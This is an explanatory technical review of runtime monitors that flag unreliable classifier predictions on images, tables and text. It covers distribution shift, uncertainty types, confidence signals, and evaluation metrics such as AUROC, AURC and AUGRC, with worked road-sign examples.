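# Runtime reliability monitoring of machine learning classifiers for images, tabular data and text

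## What a runtime monitor does and what it can see

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a row of a table or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers train it on examples with known correct answers, called labels, and then measure its accuracy on labelled examples they held back. Once the classifier is in use, new inputs usually arrive without labels. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 studies and describe the usual workaround, which is to watch the inputs and predictions for changes and treat those changes as a stand-in for accuracy.

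A runtime monitor runs alongside a classifier and assesses whether its predictions can be trusted, without access to the correct answers. For each input or batch of inputs, the monitor computes a signal, which is a number that should be higher when the classifier is more likely to be wrong.

*Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car that reads road signs. The classifier returns "speed limit 80" for a sign, and the car has no correct label to check this against. If the monitor accepts the prediction, the car acts on it. If the monitor rejects it, the car consults its GPS data or asks the driver to take over. The monitor can also raise an alarm about the classifier as a whole if a day's worth of signs produces signals unlike those from testing. Khokhar and colleagues expect the monitor to turn wrong predictions into rejections, which the rest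 of the system can handle, rather than to make the classifier more accurate. Some correct predictions are rejected too, and a monitor that rejected everything would be useless even though it let no errors through.

### From input to predicted class

A neural network classifies in stages, which Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, set out in the usual notation. Most of the network serves to turn the input *x* into a vector of numbers φ(*x*), the features. The final layer multiplies the features by a matrix of weights *W* and adds a constant *b* for each class. The results are the logits, one raw score per class:

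z = Wφ(x) + b

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. That probability is called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and it is the standard measure of a classifier's confidence. ViT-B/16, a widely used image network, computes 1,000 logits from 768 features, and MSP reduces all of these values to one number.

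With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Doubling the logits raises the first probability to 0.98 without changing the order of the classes. The output is this sensitive because the softmax uses the exponential function. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute much misplaced confidence to the exponential function. When they fed random noise to a network for handwritten digits, its average maximum softmax probability (MSP) was 91%.

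What a monitor can read depends on its access to the classifier. With black-box access, it gets the input and whatever the classifier's interface returns, which may be the predicted class alone or the class with its probabilities. It can also send in altered copies of the input and compare the results. With full access, it can read the features, logits and weights as well. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 9, 7 and 6 produce the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1. A monitor that has only the probabilities can therefore work out the gaps between logits but not their overall level, and it cannot recover the features. Some monitors also need access to the training data, which is separate from access to the classifier.

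Not every classifier has all of these stages. Khokhar and colleagues note that tree-boosting ensembles, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, tend to work better than neural networks on tabular data. These ensembles produce class scores and probabilities, but they have no feature vector just before a final layer.

The inputs also differ. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers on a common scale. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and no single pixel matters much. A table row might hold twenty columns in different units, some numeric and some categorical, such as age, income and postcode. The distance between two rows has no obvious definition, and one wrong cell can decide the outcome. A text is a sequence of words of no fixed length, and a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel value can. Replacing one word may change the meaning completely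 or not at all. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces a scathing film review that a model correctly labelled negative, but labelled positive when "this sorry movie" was changed to "that sorry movie".

### Why predictions go wrong

Some errors occur even though nothing has changed since training. An input can be so ambiguous that even a perfect classifier could only guess. Inputs from classes that look alike can be nearly as ambiguous. The ten-class image classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026) confused cats and dogs more than any other pair, labelling 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs. An input can also fall into a gap in the training data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an overturned truck. The classifier has a class for trucks, but its training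 data included hardly any in that position.

Other errors follow from distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it meets in use. Write p(x) for how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) for the probability of each label given the input. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) separates three types by what stays fixed:

- Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. A classifier that learned dogs from photographs and then meets drawings of dogs, an example from *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), faces new inputs with the old right answers.
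- Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change, while the inputs within each class look as they did before.
- Under concept shift, p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes, so the same input now has a different right answer.

Real shifts rarely fit only one of these categories. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the change in human height and weight over the last century as an example of covariate shift, but p(y|x) can change too. If a classifier infers a person's sex from height, and both sexes have grown taller, then the probability that someone 175 centimetres tall is male has also changed.

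Two other causes don't fit neatly into any of the three definitions. One is a new class, for which the classifier has no right answer. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a system whose training data had no class for dogs. The other is a faulty input, which a sensor or data pipeline has damaged before it reaches the classifier. All of these causes can affect images, tables and text.

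| Cause of error | Image | Table row | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous input | A blurred animal, cat or dog | Two loan applicants with identical entries, of whom one repays | "Unforgettable", as a complete film review |
| Gap in the training data | A car seen from directly above | A 19-year-old applicant with a very high income | A complaint in a regional dialect |
| Covariate shift | Night scenes, after training on daylight | Older applicants than in the training years | Tweets, after training on newspapers |
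| Label shift | A winter in which more chest scans show pneumonia | A wave of fraud among card payments | A week in which spam doubles its share |
| Concept shift | Skin photographs, after doctors redraw the line between two diagnoses | The same income and debts, but fewer repayments in a recession | A harmless phrase that has become a slur |
| New class | A vehicle type that came to market after training | A network attack of an unknown type | A news topic absent from training |
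| Faulty input | Dead pixels | A missing value or a wrong unit | Garbled characters |

Terminology varies between works. For instance, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) counts the arrival of a new class as a label shift.

Without labels, a monitor has no direct evidence about p(y|x). It therefore cannot detect pure concept shift, in which p(y|x) changes but the input distribution does not, because the classifier keeps giving the same answers with the same confidence. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) accordingly limits label-free detection to drifts that also change the input distribution. Even then, the monitor may not be able to determine how the drift affects accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the original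 labelled data and the new unlabelled inputs are not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy, unless some assumption about the shift fixes the new p(y|x).

Suppose, for example, that 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones cough, and that half the patients in the training data are sick. A classifier that calls every cougher sick is wrong 20% of the time. The share of patients who cough then rises from 60% to 78%. Under label shift, those coughing rates stay the same within each group, so 80% of patients must now be sick, and the error rate has fallen to 14%. Under covariate shift, a cougher is still sick with probability 75% and a non-cougher with probability 12.5%, and the error rate has risen to about 22%. The inputs are identical in the two cases, so any accuracy a monitor reports from them depends on an assumption, stated or not, about which shift occurred.

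A shift is harmful if it lowers the classifier's accuracy and benign if it does not, which depends on the classifier as well as the data. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) illustrates this with a shift that has opposite effects on two models. Ferreira and colleagues make a similar point about single inputs: some that are unlike the training data are harmless, while some familiar ones lead to errors. They therefore want researchers to test whether monitors catch wrong predictions rather than strange inputs.

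### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty about a prediction into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili would give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary can settle only the question about the word. In a classifier, overlapping classes cause aleatoric uncertainty, and gaps in the training data cause epistemic uncertainty.

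The standard formula splits total uncertainty accordingly. Let H be entropy, which measures how evenly probability spreads over the possible answers, and let J stand for the unknown facts about how labels arise. Then, given the training data,

H(Y) = H(Y | J) + I(J; Y)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the label Y that would remain if J were known (aleatoric). The second, the mutual information, is the uncertainty that knowing J would remove (epistemic). For example, if two equally plausible models both give "yes" a probability of 50% on a yes-or-no question, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one model gives "yes" 100% and the other gives it 0%, the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so a monitor that receives only the averaged probabilities cannot distinguish them.

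The distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty matters in practice because the remedies differ. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that it may be irrelevant to a system that must answer immediately. If a system can refuse or delay, a second sensor or an extra column may resolve an ambiguous case, and more labelled examples may fill a gap in the data. They also show that the distinction depends on which measurements are available. Two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly when a second is added, so a developer can sometimes remove uncertainty that seemed irreducible.

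Recent papers are more critical of the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes a learner that has ruled out all but two models, each certain of a different answer. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still possible. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) disputes the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data removes. In Young's example, all the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, and the question concerns another region, where a hidden bit fixes the label. The mutual information stays at one bit however large the training set grows, yet one labelled example from the second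 region removes it entirely. So when a monitor rejects inputs from a region the training data never covered, collecting more of the usual data will not help.

### Three families of signal

Runtime monitors use three main kinds of signal. Confidence signals use the classifier's own output, most simply 1 − MSP, where MSP is the maximum softmax probability. Distance signals measure how far an input lies from the training data, usually in feature space. Disagreement signals compare several classifiers' predictions for the same input, or predictions for altered copies of it.

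A monitor can apply any of them to one input, to decide what happens to that prediction, or to a batch, to check whether the classifier still works. An average over thousands of inputs can reveal a drift too small to notice in any one of them, but it can also barely change while errors rise sharply. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes a classifier trained on Telegram data from January and run unchanged until May. Its error rate rose from 13.4% to 34.6%. The average of 1 − MSP, which needs no labels, rose only from 0.212 to 0.242, and it fell slightly between March and May while errors kept rising. Batch alarms can also go off over benign shifts, which methods such as the one in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) try to ignore.

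### From the reject option to the softmax baseline

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is older than modern neural networks. The engineer C. K. Chow worked it out in two papers, of 1957 and 1970, both of which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. The first concerned machines that read characters in magnetic ink on documents such as cheques, where poor printing could make one numeral look like another. Chow's rule was to reject a character whenever the probability of its most likely class fell below 1 − t. The threshold t comes from costs:

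t = (cost of a rejection − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer)

If correct answers cost nothing and a manual check costs a twentieth as much as an error, t is 0.05, and the machine should accept only characters it identifies with at least 95% probability.

The 1957 paper proved that no other rule gives fewer rejections at the same error rate. The 1970 paper described how errors and rejections trade off under this rule. It showed that the error rate can never exceed t, and that an operator can calculate it without labels from the rejection rates at different thresholds. This calculation relies on Chow's assumption that the machine has the true class probabilities. Chow acknowledged that designers rarely know these in full, and suggested checking the model by comparing the predicted trade-off with the observed one. Researchers now describe the trade-off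 in terms of coverage, the share of predictions a monitor accepts, and selective risk, the error rate among accepted predictions.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (ICLR 2017) asked how much of this still holds when the probabilities come from a neural network's softmax and are often wrong. They tested MSP, the simplest signal available, on two tasks: failure detection, which means telling wrong predictions from right ones, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means telling inputs unlike the training data from inputs like it. MSP was a poor estimate of the probability that a prediction was correct, since the network's wrong predictions on handwritten digits had an average MSP of 86%. It was still good for ranking predictions. A randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher MSP than a randomly chosen wrong one 97% of the time on digits, 87% on small photographs in 100 classes and 82% on film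 reviews. Results for OOD detection varied more. On the same scale, MSP scored 95% at separating product reviews from film reviews, but only 75% when the unfamiliar texts were newsgroup posts on topics left out of training.

They presented MSP as a baseline, and it has proved hard to beat for failure detection. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that, in careful evaluations, elaborate alternatives rarely outperform MSP and other simple scores that use the same logits.

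## How a monitor's performance is measured

Evaluating a monitor requires labelled data to show which predictions were wrong. The evaluator runs the classifier and the monitor on examples held back from training, marks each prediction right or wrong, and checks whether the monitor gave higher signals to the wrong ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained their percentages for MSP from this kind of test.

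Suppose the car's classifier has read ten road signs and got two of them wrong, and the monitor's signal is 1 − MSP. The table lists the signs from the lowest signal to the highest, the order in which the monitor would accept them as its threshold rises. Each row shows the coverage and selective risk if the monitor accepted that sign and every sign above it.

| Position | Signal | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
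|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.02 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.03 | wrong | 30% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 0.05 | right | 40% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 0.08 | right | 50% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 0.10 | right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.15 | right | 70% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.25 | right | 80% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 0.40 | right | 90% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 20.0% |

### Results at one threshold

If the monitor rejects every prediction with a signal above 0.20, it accepts seven of the ten, so coverage is 70%. One of those seven is wrong, which gives a selective risk of 14%, compared with an error rate of 20% without a monitor. The monitor rejects one of the two errors (50%) and two of the eight correct predictions (25%).

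A stricter threshold does not always lower the selective risk. At a threshold of 0.04, the monitor accepts only three signs. The classifier misread one of them, the sign at position 3, with 97% confidence, so the selective risk is 33%, higher than with no monitor.

Figures like these suit a finished system whose threshold is known, but researchers comparing signals usually want a result that does not depend on one threshold. *ShiftGuard* reports selective risk at four coverage levels from 50% to 90%, along with AUROC and AURC, which cover every threshold.

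### AUROC and AURC

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher signal than a randomly chosen correct prediction. If ten predictions are ranked from lowest to highest signal and the errors are at positions 3 and 10, the two errors and eight correct predictions make 16 pairs. The error at position 10 has a higher signal than all eight correct predictions, and the error at position 3 has a higher signal than two of them, so AUROC is 10/16, or 0.625. Chance level is 0.5. AUROC is also the area under the curve that plots the share of errors rejected against the share of correct predictions rejected as the threshold changes.

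Tied signals count as half a win, a convention that *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) states explicitly. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that the softmax often rounds very high probabilities to exactly 1, so that they tie and their order is lost. For a vision transformer, a type of image network, on the ten-class photograph set CIFAR-10, using 32-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones cut the AUROC of MSP from 0.95 to 0.86. If a new signal beats MSP by a few points, the difference may therefore be due only to rounding.

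AURC is the average of the selective risk over all levels of coverage. If Rₖ is the selective risk when the monitor accepts the *k* predictions with the lowest signals, then

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

For the ten signs, this is the average of the last column of the table, 0.153. Lower is better.

*UtilityBench* (2026) rewrites AURC as a sum over errors, in which an error at position *j* adds (1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/N) / N. With N = 10, the error at position 3 adds 0.143 and the one at position 10 adds 0.010, so a single confident mistake accounts for 93% of the AURC. If a recheck showed that the sign at position 3 was mislabelled and the classifier was right, AURC would fall from 0.153 to 0.010.

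The problem remains with real test sets, even though they are larger. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), which used 917 images, states that AURC estimates from small samples are biased and variable. It therefore reports the AURC for each split of the data as well as a pooled figure.

### Separating the monitor from the classifier

AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the monitor's ranking. Even a perfect monitor, which puts both misread signs last, has an AURC of 0.031, because it must accept them to reach full coverage. With a worse classifier that misreads five of the ten signs, a perfect monitor has an AURC of 0.177, which is higher than the 0.153 of the mediocre monitor above.

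Jaeger and colleagues regard this mixture as an advantage because some signals change the classifier. They compared MSP averaged over Monte Carlo dropout, a technique that runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, with ConfidNet, an additional network trained to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the true class. ConfidNet had the better AUROC on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, leaving fewer errors to detect, and it had the better (lower) AURC, 0.067 against 0.073. A method can even improve AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the extra errors are easy to detect.

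To judge the ranking alone, researchers often subtract a perfect monitor's AURC from the monitor's own, which gives the excess AURC. For the ten signs it is 0.153 − 0.031 = 0.122. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) then divides the excess by the difference in AURC between a random and a perfect monitor, so that a perfect monitor scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The road-sign monitor scores 0.72.

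Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that neither correction fixes the underlying problem. Excess AURC still depends on accuracy, and both versions keep AURC's heavy weighting of confident errors. They propose to average a different quantity, the generalized risk, which is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all predictions instead of the accepted ones. At 30% coverage, the misread sign at position 3 then counts as one error in ten and not one in three. The area under the resulting curve is the AUGRC, and for right-or-wrong errors it has a simple formula:

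AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

For the ten signs this is 0.375 × 0.8 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.08. Averaged over all thresholds, 8% of all predictions are errors that the monitor lets through.

The next table compares the road-sign monitor, now called monitor A, with alternatives. Monitor B puts the two errors at positions 5 and 7. The values for random monitors are averages over all possible orders.

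| Monitor | Errors in ten | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 2 | 0.625 | 0.153 | 0.122 | 0.080 |
| Monitor B | 2 | 0.563 | 0.132 | 0.101 | 0.090 |
| Perfect | 2 | 1 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Random | 2 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.169 | 0.100 |
| Perfect | 5 | 1 | 0.177 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Random | 5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.323 | 0.250 |

Monitor B is worse than monitor A at ranking errors but has the better AURC, because both of its errors come after position 3. AUGRC ranks the two monitors in the same order as AUROC. The two random monitors are equally useless, but one has almost twice the excess AURC of the other.

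Traub and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. On CIFAR-10, one method had both higher accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse AURC, largely because of a few very confident errors among 446. Those errors were on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Ranking 13 signals by AUGRC instead of AURC changed the top three on five of six datasets. The choice of metric does not always matter this much. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) compared its method with a baseline by both metrics and reached the same conclusions with each.

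The formula implies that AUGRC ranks signals exactly as AUROC does when they all come from one unchanged classifier, because accuracy is then constant. AUGRC adds information when the methods being compared alter the classifier. AURC remains common, and its emphasis on confident errors may suit a system that will act only on its most confident predictions.

None of these metrics distinguishes a trivial error from a dangerous one. Reading "speed limit 80" as "speed limit 70" counts the same as missing a stop sign. *UtilityBench* proves that two systems can have identical AURC and excess AURC even when one system's errors are far more serious, and that the same is true of any metric that depends only on where the errors fall in the ranking.

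### Calibration is a separate property

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. *ShiftGuard* uses 15 bins of equal width.

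Calibration does not measure whether a signal can pick out individual errors. Suppose the classifier reports 80% confidence for each of the ten signs and gets eight right. Its calibration error is zero, but the monitor has no basis for rejecting one sign rather than another, so AUROC is 0.5. If the classifier instead reports 99% for the eight correct predictions and 98% for the two wrong ones, AUROC is 1, and a threshold between the two values removes every error. But all ten predictions fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 98.8% and accuracy is 80%, so the calibration error is high, at 0.188.

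Jaeger and colleagues conclude that a monitor which only accepts or rejects needs good ranking but not calibration. An operator can find the threshold that rejects 20% of labelled test cases without interpreting the signal as a probability. Calibration matters when a person reads the signal as a probability, or when a rule such as Chow's compares it with the harm an error would cause. Calibration is also often easier to repair than ranking. Platt scaling, for example, fits an S-shaped curve that converts a signal into a probability. If the curve rises throughout, it preserves the order of the values, so it cannot improve a bad ranking.

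Two other common measures, the Brier score (the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the true outcome) and the negative log-likelihood, depend on both properties at once, so a better value does not show that a monitor will catch more errors. Neither measure can be used with most distance signals, because both require probabilities.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

A test of OOD detection uses the same AUROC calculation, but the evaluator labels each input as familiar or unfamiliar rather than each prediction as right or wrong. The same monitor can therefore get very different scores on the two tests.

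Suppose that snow covers three of the ten signs, the training data contained no snow, and the classifier still classifies all three correctly. Its two errors are on clean signs in daylight. A detector that gives the snowy signs the three highest signals has an OOD AUROC of 1 but is a poor failure detector. Both errors rank below three correct predictions, so its failure AUROC is at most 0.625. If its ordering of the clean signs is unrelated to the errors, its expected failure AUROC is 0.31, worse than chance. Rejecting the three snowy signs would raise the error rate among accepted predictions from 20% to 29%.

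Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, warn that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety. The alternative, which they call out-of-model-scope detection, is to test monitors on wrong predictions. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts their definition and points out that even the training data usually contain examples that the classifier gets wrong. Conversely, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) notes that signals based on the classifier's uncertainty flag familiar inputs that are merely ambiguous and miss unfamiliar ones that the classifier labels confidently.

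An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021), scored each alarm separately on whether the input was unfamiliar and on whether cancelling the prediction avoided a mistake. On familiar traffic signs, adding any of three monitors lowered the overall system's score from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, because the monitors cancelled so many correct predictions. The classifier was a small, old design and the monitors' thresholds were rough, so the size of the drop may not carry over to better systems.

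The two tasks coincide for new classes, where every prediction is wrong by definition. Jaeger and colleagues' results fit this pattern when they compared MSP with a distance signal on CIFAR-100, using a vision transformer. On images from entirely new classes, the distance signal did better, with an AURC of 0.219 against 0.238 for MSP (lower is better). On unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, which the classifier could still get right, MSP did far better, with 0.070 against 0.158. A shift in a whole batch may likewise be harmful or benign.

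### Separate thresholds for unfamiliar inputs and for errors

A deployed monitor will receive both familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong and inputs from new classes. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, argue that one signal cannot handle both well, and that testing detection of each separately can lead to contradictory conclusions. In their example, a training method called CutMix improved OOD detection but made the classifier's errors on familiar images harder to detect.

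Their monitor has one signal for unfamiliarity and another for likely error, each with its own threshold, and accepts a prediction only if it passes both. To score it, they mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs in one test set and calculate two quantities:

- Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly classified.
- Recall is the share of all familiar inputs that the monitor accepts and the classifier gets right.

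The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For example, a test set might contain the ten road signs and five billboards, a class the classifier never learned. If the monitor accepts one billboard and seven signs, six of which the classifier read correctly, precision is 6/8, recall is 6/10 and F1 is 0.67. Even a perfect monitor would reach only 0.89, because recall cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy on the signs, and the classifier misread two of the ten.

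DS-F1, where DS stands for double scoring, is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test set. DS-AURC similarly extends AURC to pairs of thresholds. Coverage here is the share of familiar inputs accepted, and every accepted OOD input counts as an error. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so DS-AURC takes the pair with the lowest risk at each coverage level and averages those risks.

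Li and colleagues ran their tests on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that divides unfamiliar images into near-OOD sets, which resemble the training data, and far-OOD sets, which do not. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, near-OOD images include everyday photographs from CIFAR-10, and far-OOD images include handwritten digits and textures. Li and colleagues always used MSP as the error signal and paired it with a range of OOD signals. The table gives the best (lowest) DS-AURC that any pairing achieved.

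| Training data | Unfamiliar images | AURC, MSP alone | DS-AURC, MSP with the best OOD signal | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.203 | 0.196 | 3% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.368 | 0.313 | 15% |
| ImageNet | near | 0.241 | 0.226 | 6% |
| ImageNet | far | 0.098 | 0.077 | 21% |

The second signal helps considerably with very different (far-OOD) images and only a little with similar (near-OOD) ones. The gains in F1 follow the same pattern but are smaller. On CIFAR-100, the best pairing raised F1 from 67.4 to 67.7 (out of 100) for near-OOD images and from 57.0 to 59.2 for far-OOD images. A signal that performs poorly alone can still be useful in combination with another. On the far-OOD images of CIFAR-100, the best signal to combine with MSP had an AURC of 0.549 alone, much worse than MSP's 0.368.

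The paper also tested OOD signals as the error signal and found that performance fell, most sharply for a method called ViM. The ViM result is doubtful, because using ViM in both roles should give the same near-OOD result as using ViM alone, but the paper gives 0.680 for one and 0.271 for the other.

Some of the advantage of double scoring is built into the metrics. A single threshold is a special case of two, with the other set so low that everything passes. Li and colleagues prove that the best pair therefore can't be worse than the best single threshold, so the experiments can only show how large the gain is. The benchmark's unfamiliar images also all come from new classes. Under these metrics, accepting a snowy sign that the classifier read correctly would count as an error if the evaluator had marked snow as OOD.

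A more practical objection is that nobody can search for the best thresholds in deployment, because the search requires labels. Li and colleagues tested how much this matters. They chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, then applied them to a test with handwritten digits:

| Signals used | F1 with thresholds chosen beforehand | Best F1 in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| MSP only | 24.4 | 27.2 |
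| OOD signal only | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using both signals still gave the best result with thresholds chosen beforehand, but by only 1.1 points over the OOD signal alone. Choosing the thresholds beforehand lowered the result by 5.9 points, so a single OOD signal with an ideal threshold would have performed better than the pair with thresholds chosen beforehand. The best MSP threshold also fell from a required confidence of 93% on the tuning data to 37% on the test data. Methods that certify an error rate for a chosen threshold have the same problem, since their guarantees depend on new data resembling the data used to set the threshold.

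DS-F1 and DS-AURC therefore measure what a pair of signals could achieve, not what a deployed monitor will achieve. Estimating a deployed monitor's performance requires fixing every setting on one set of data and measuring on another. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* does this for its combined signals, fitting the weights on 3,080 patients and testing them on another 3,081 from the same source and on patients from other hospitals.

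## Signals read from the classifier's own confidence

MSP uses only a classifier's largest probability, but other confidence signals use more of the classifier's output. For a classifier with K classes, z₁ to z_K are the logits and p₁ to p_K are the softmax probabilities. The highest probability is p₍₁₎ and the second highest is p₍₂₎. Each formula gives a higher value when the prediction looks riskier.

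| Signal | Formula | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − MSP | 1 − p₍₁₎ | Probabilities |
| Entropy | −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ | Probabilities |
| Negative margin | −(p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎) | Probabilities |
| Negative maximum logit | −maxᵢ zᵢ | Logits |
| Energy | −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) | Logits |

The first three also work for classifiers without logits, such as decision trees. A language model can also state its confidence in words. The next table applies the formulas to three inputs, using natural logarithms. MSP, margin and maximum logit are in their usual form, where higher means safer.

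| Input | Logits | MSP | Entropy | Margin | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2, 1 | 0.844 | 0.524 | 0.730 | 4 | −4.17 |
| B | 9, 8, 3 | 0.730 | 0.594 | 0.461 | 9 | −9.32 |
| C | 3, 1, 1 | 0.787 | 0.666 | 0.680 | 3 | −3.24 |

B is riskier than A according to MSP, because its two highest logits are close together, but much safer according to energy, because its logits are high overall. B could be a familiar kind of input that falls between two classes, while A matches every class more weakly. Energy is therefore more popular for OOD detection than for failure detection. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, as Li and colleagues did, that OOD signals generally do poorly at picking out errors.

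Energy equals log(MSP) minus the maximum logit. MSP is at least 1/K, so energy differs from the negative maximum logit by at most log K.

With two classes, MSP, entropy and margin always rank inputs the same way. If the higher probability is *p*, the margin is 2*p* − 1, which rises with *p*, and entropy falls as *p* goes from 0.5 to 1. With three or more classes, the rankings can differ. C is safer than B by MSP but riskier by entropy, because the remaining probability in C is spread across two classes instead of almost entirely on one. Margin can also rank inputs differently from MSP. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 have a higher MSP than 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275, but a smaller margin.

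### Why training inflates confidence

Most neural classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for each training example is −log of the probability given to the correct class. If the first class is correct for input A, the loss is 0.170. Doubling the logits cuts it to 0.021 and tripling them to 0.003, although the prediction was already correct. Once a network classifies its training examples correctly, scaling up the logits always lowers the loss further, so long training tends to push confidence towards 100%.

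The network also produces larger logits for new inputs that it misclassifies. If the second class is correct for A, doubling the logits gives the same wrong prediction more confidence and raises the loss from 2.17 to 4.02. This is why inflated confidence shows up on held-out data and not on the training data.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects the inflation after training by dividing every logit by one number, the temperature T:

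pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The developer freezes the network, collects its logits on labelled examples held back from training, and picks the T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss on them. A value above 1 lowers confidence and a value below 1 raises it. For example, if a two-class network always has a gap of 4 between its logits, its confidence is always 98%. If only 80% of its predictions are right, the best T is 2.9, which lowers the confidence to 80%. Training examples would not work for this step because, if the network gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero.

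Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, so temperature scaling never changes the predicted class. It can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, but only with three or more classes. With two, MSP depends only on the gap between the logits, and a larger gap gives a higher MSP at any temperature. With three, the order can flip:

| Input | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 2 |
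|---|---|---|
| A | 0.844 | 0.629 |
| B | 0.730 | 0.604 |
| C | 0.787 | 0.576 |

B overtakes C because a higher temperature gives more weight to the classes with lower logits. At very low temperatures, MSP ranks inputs only by the gap between the top two logits, which is 1 for B and 2 for C. At very high temperatures, it ranks them by the sum of the gaps between the top logit and all the others, which is 7 for B and 4 for C.

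In practice the reordering is usually small. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested three networks on CIFAR-100 and found that temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the excess AURC largely unchanged. They warn against two other calibration methods. Histogram binning creates ties by replacing all confidences within a range with a single value. Vector scaling, which adjusts each class's logit separately, has lowered AUROC in earlier tests.

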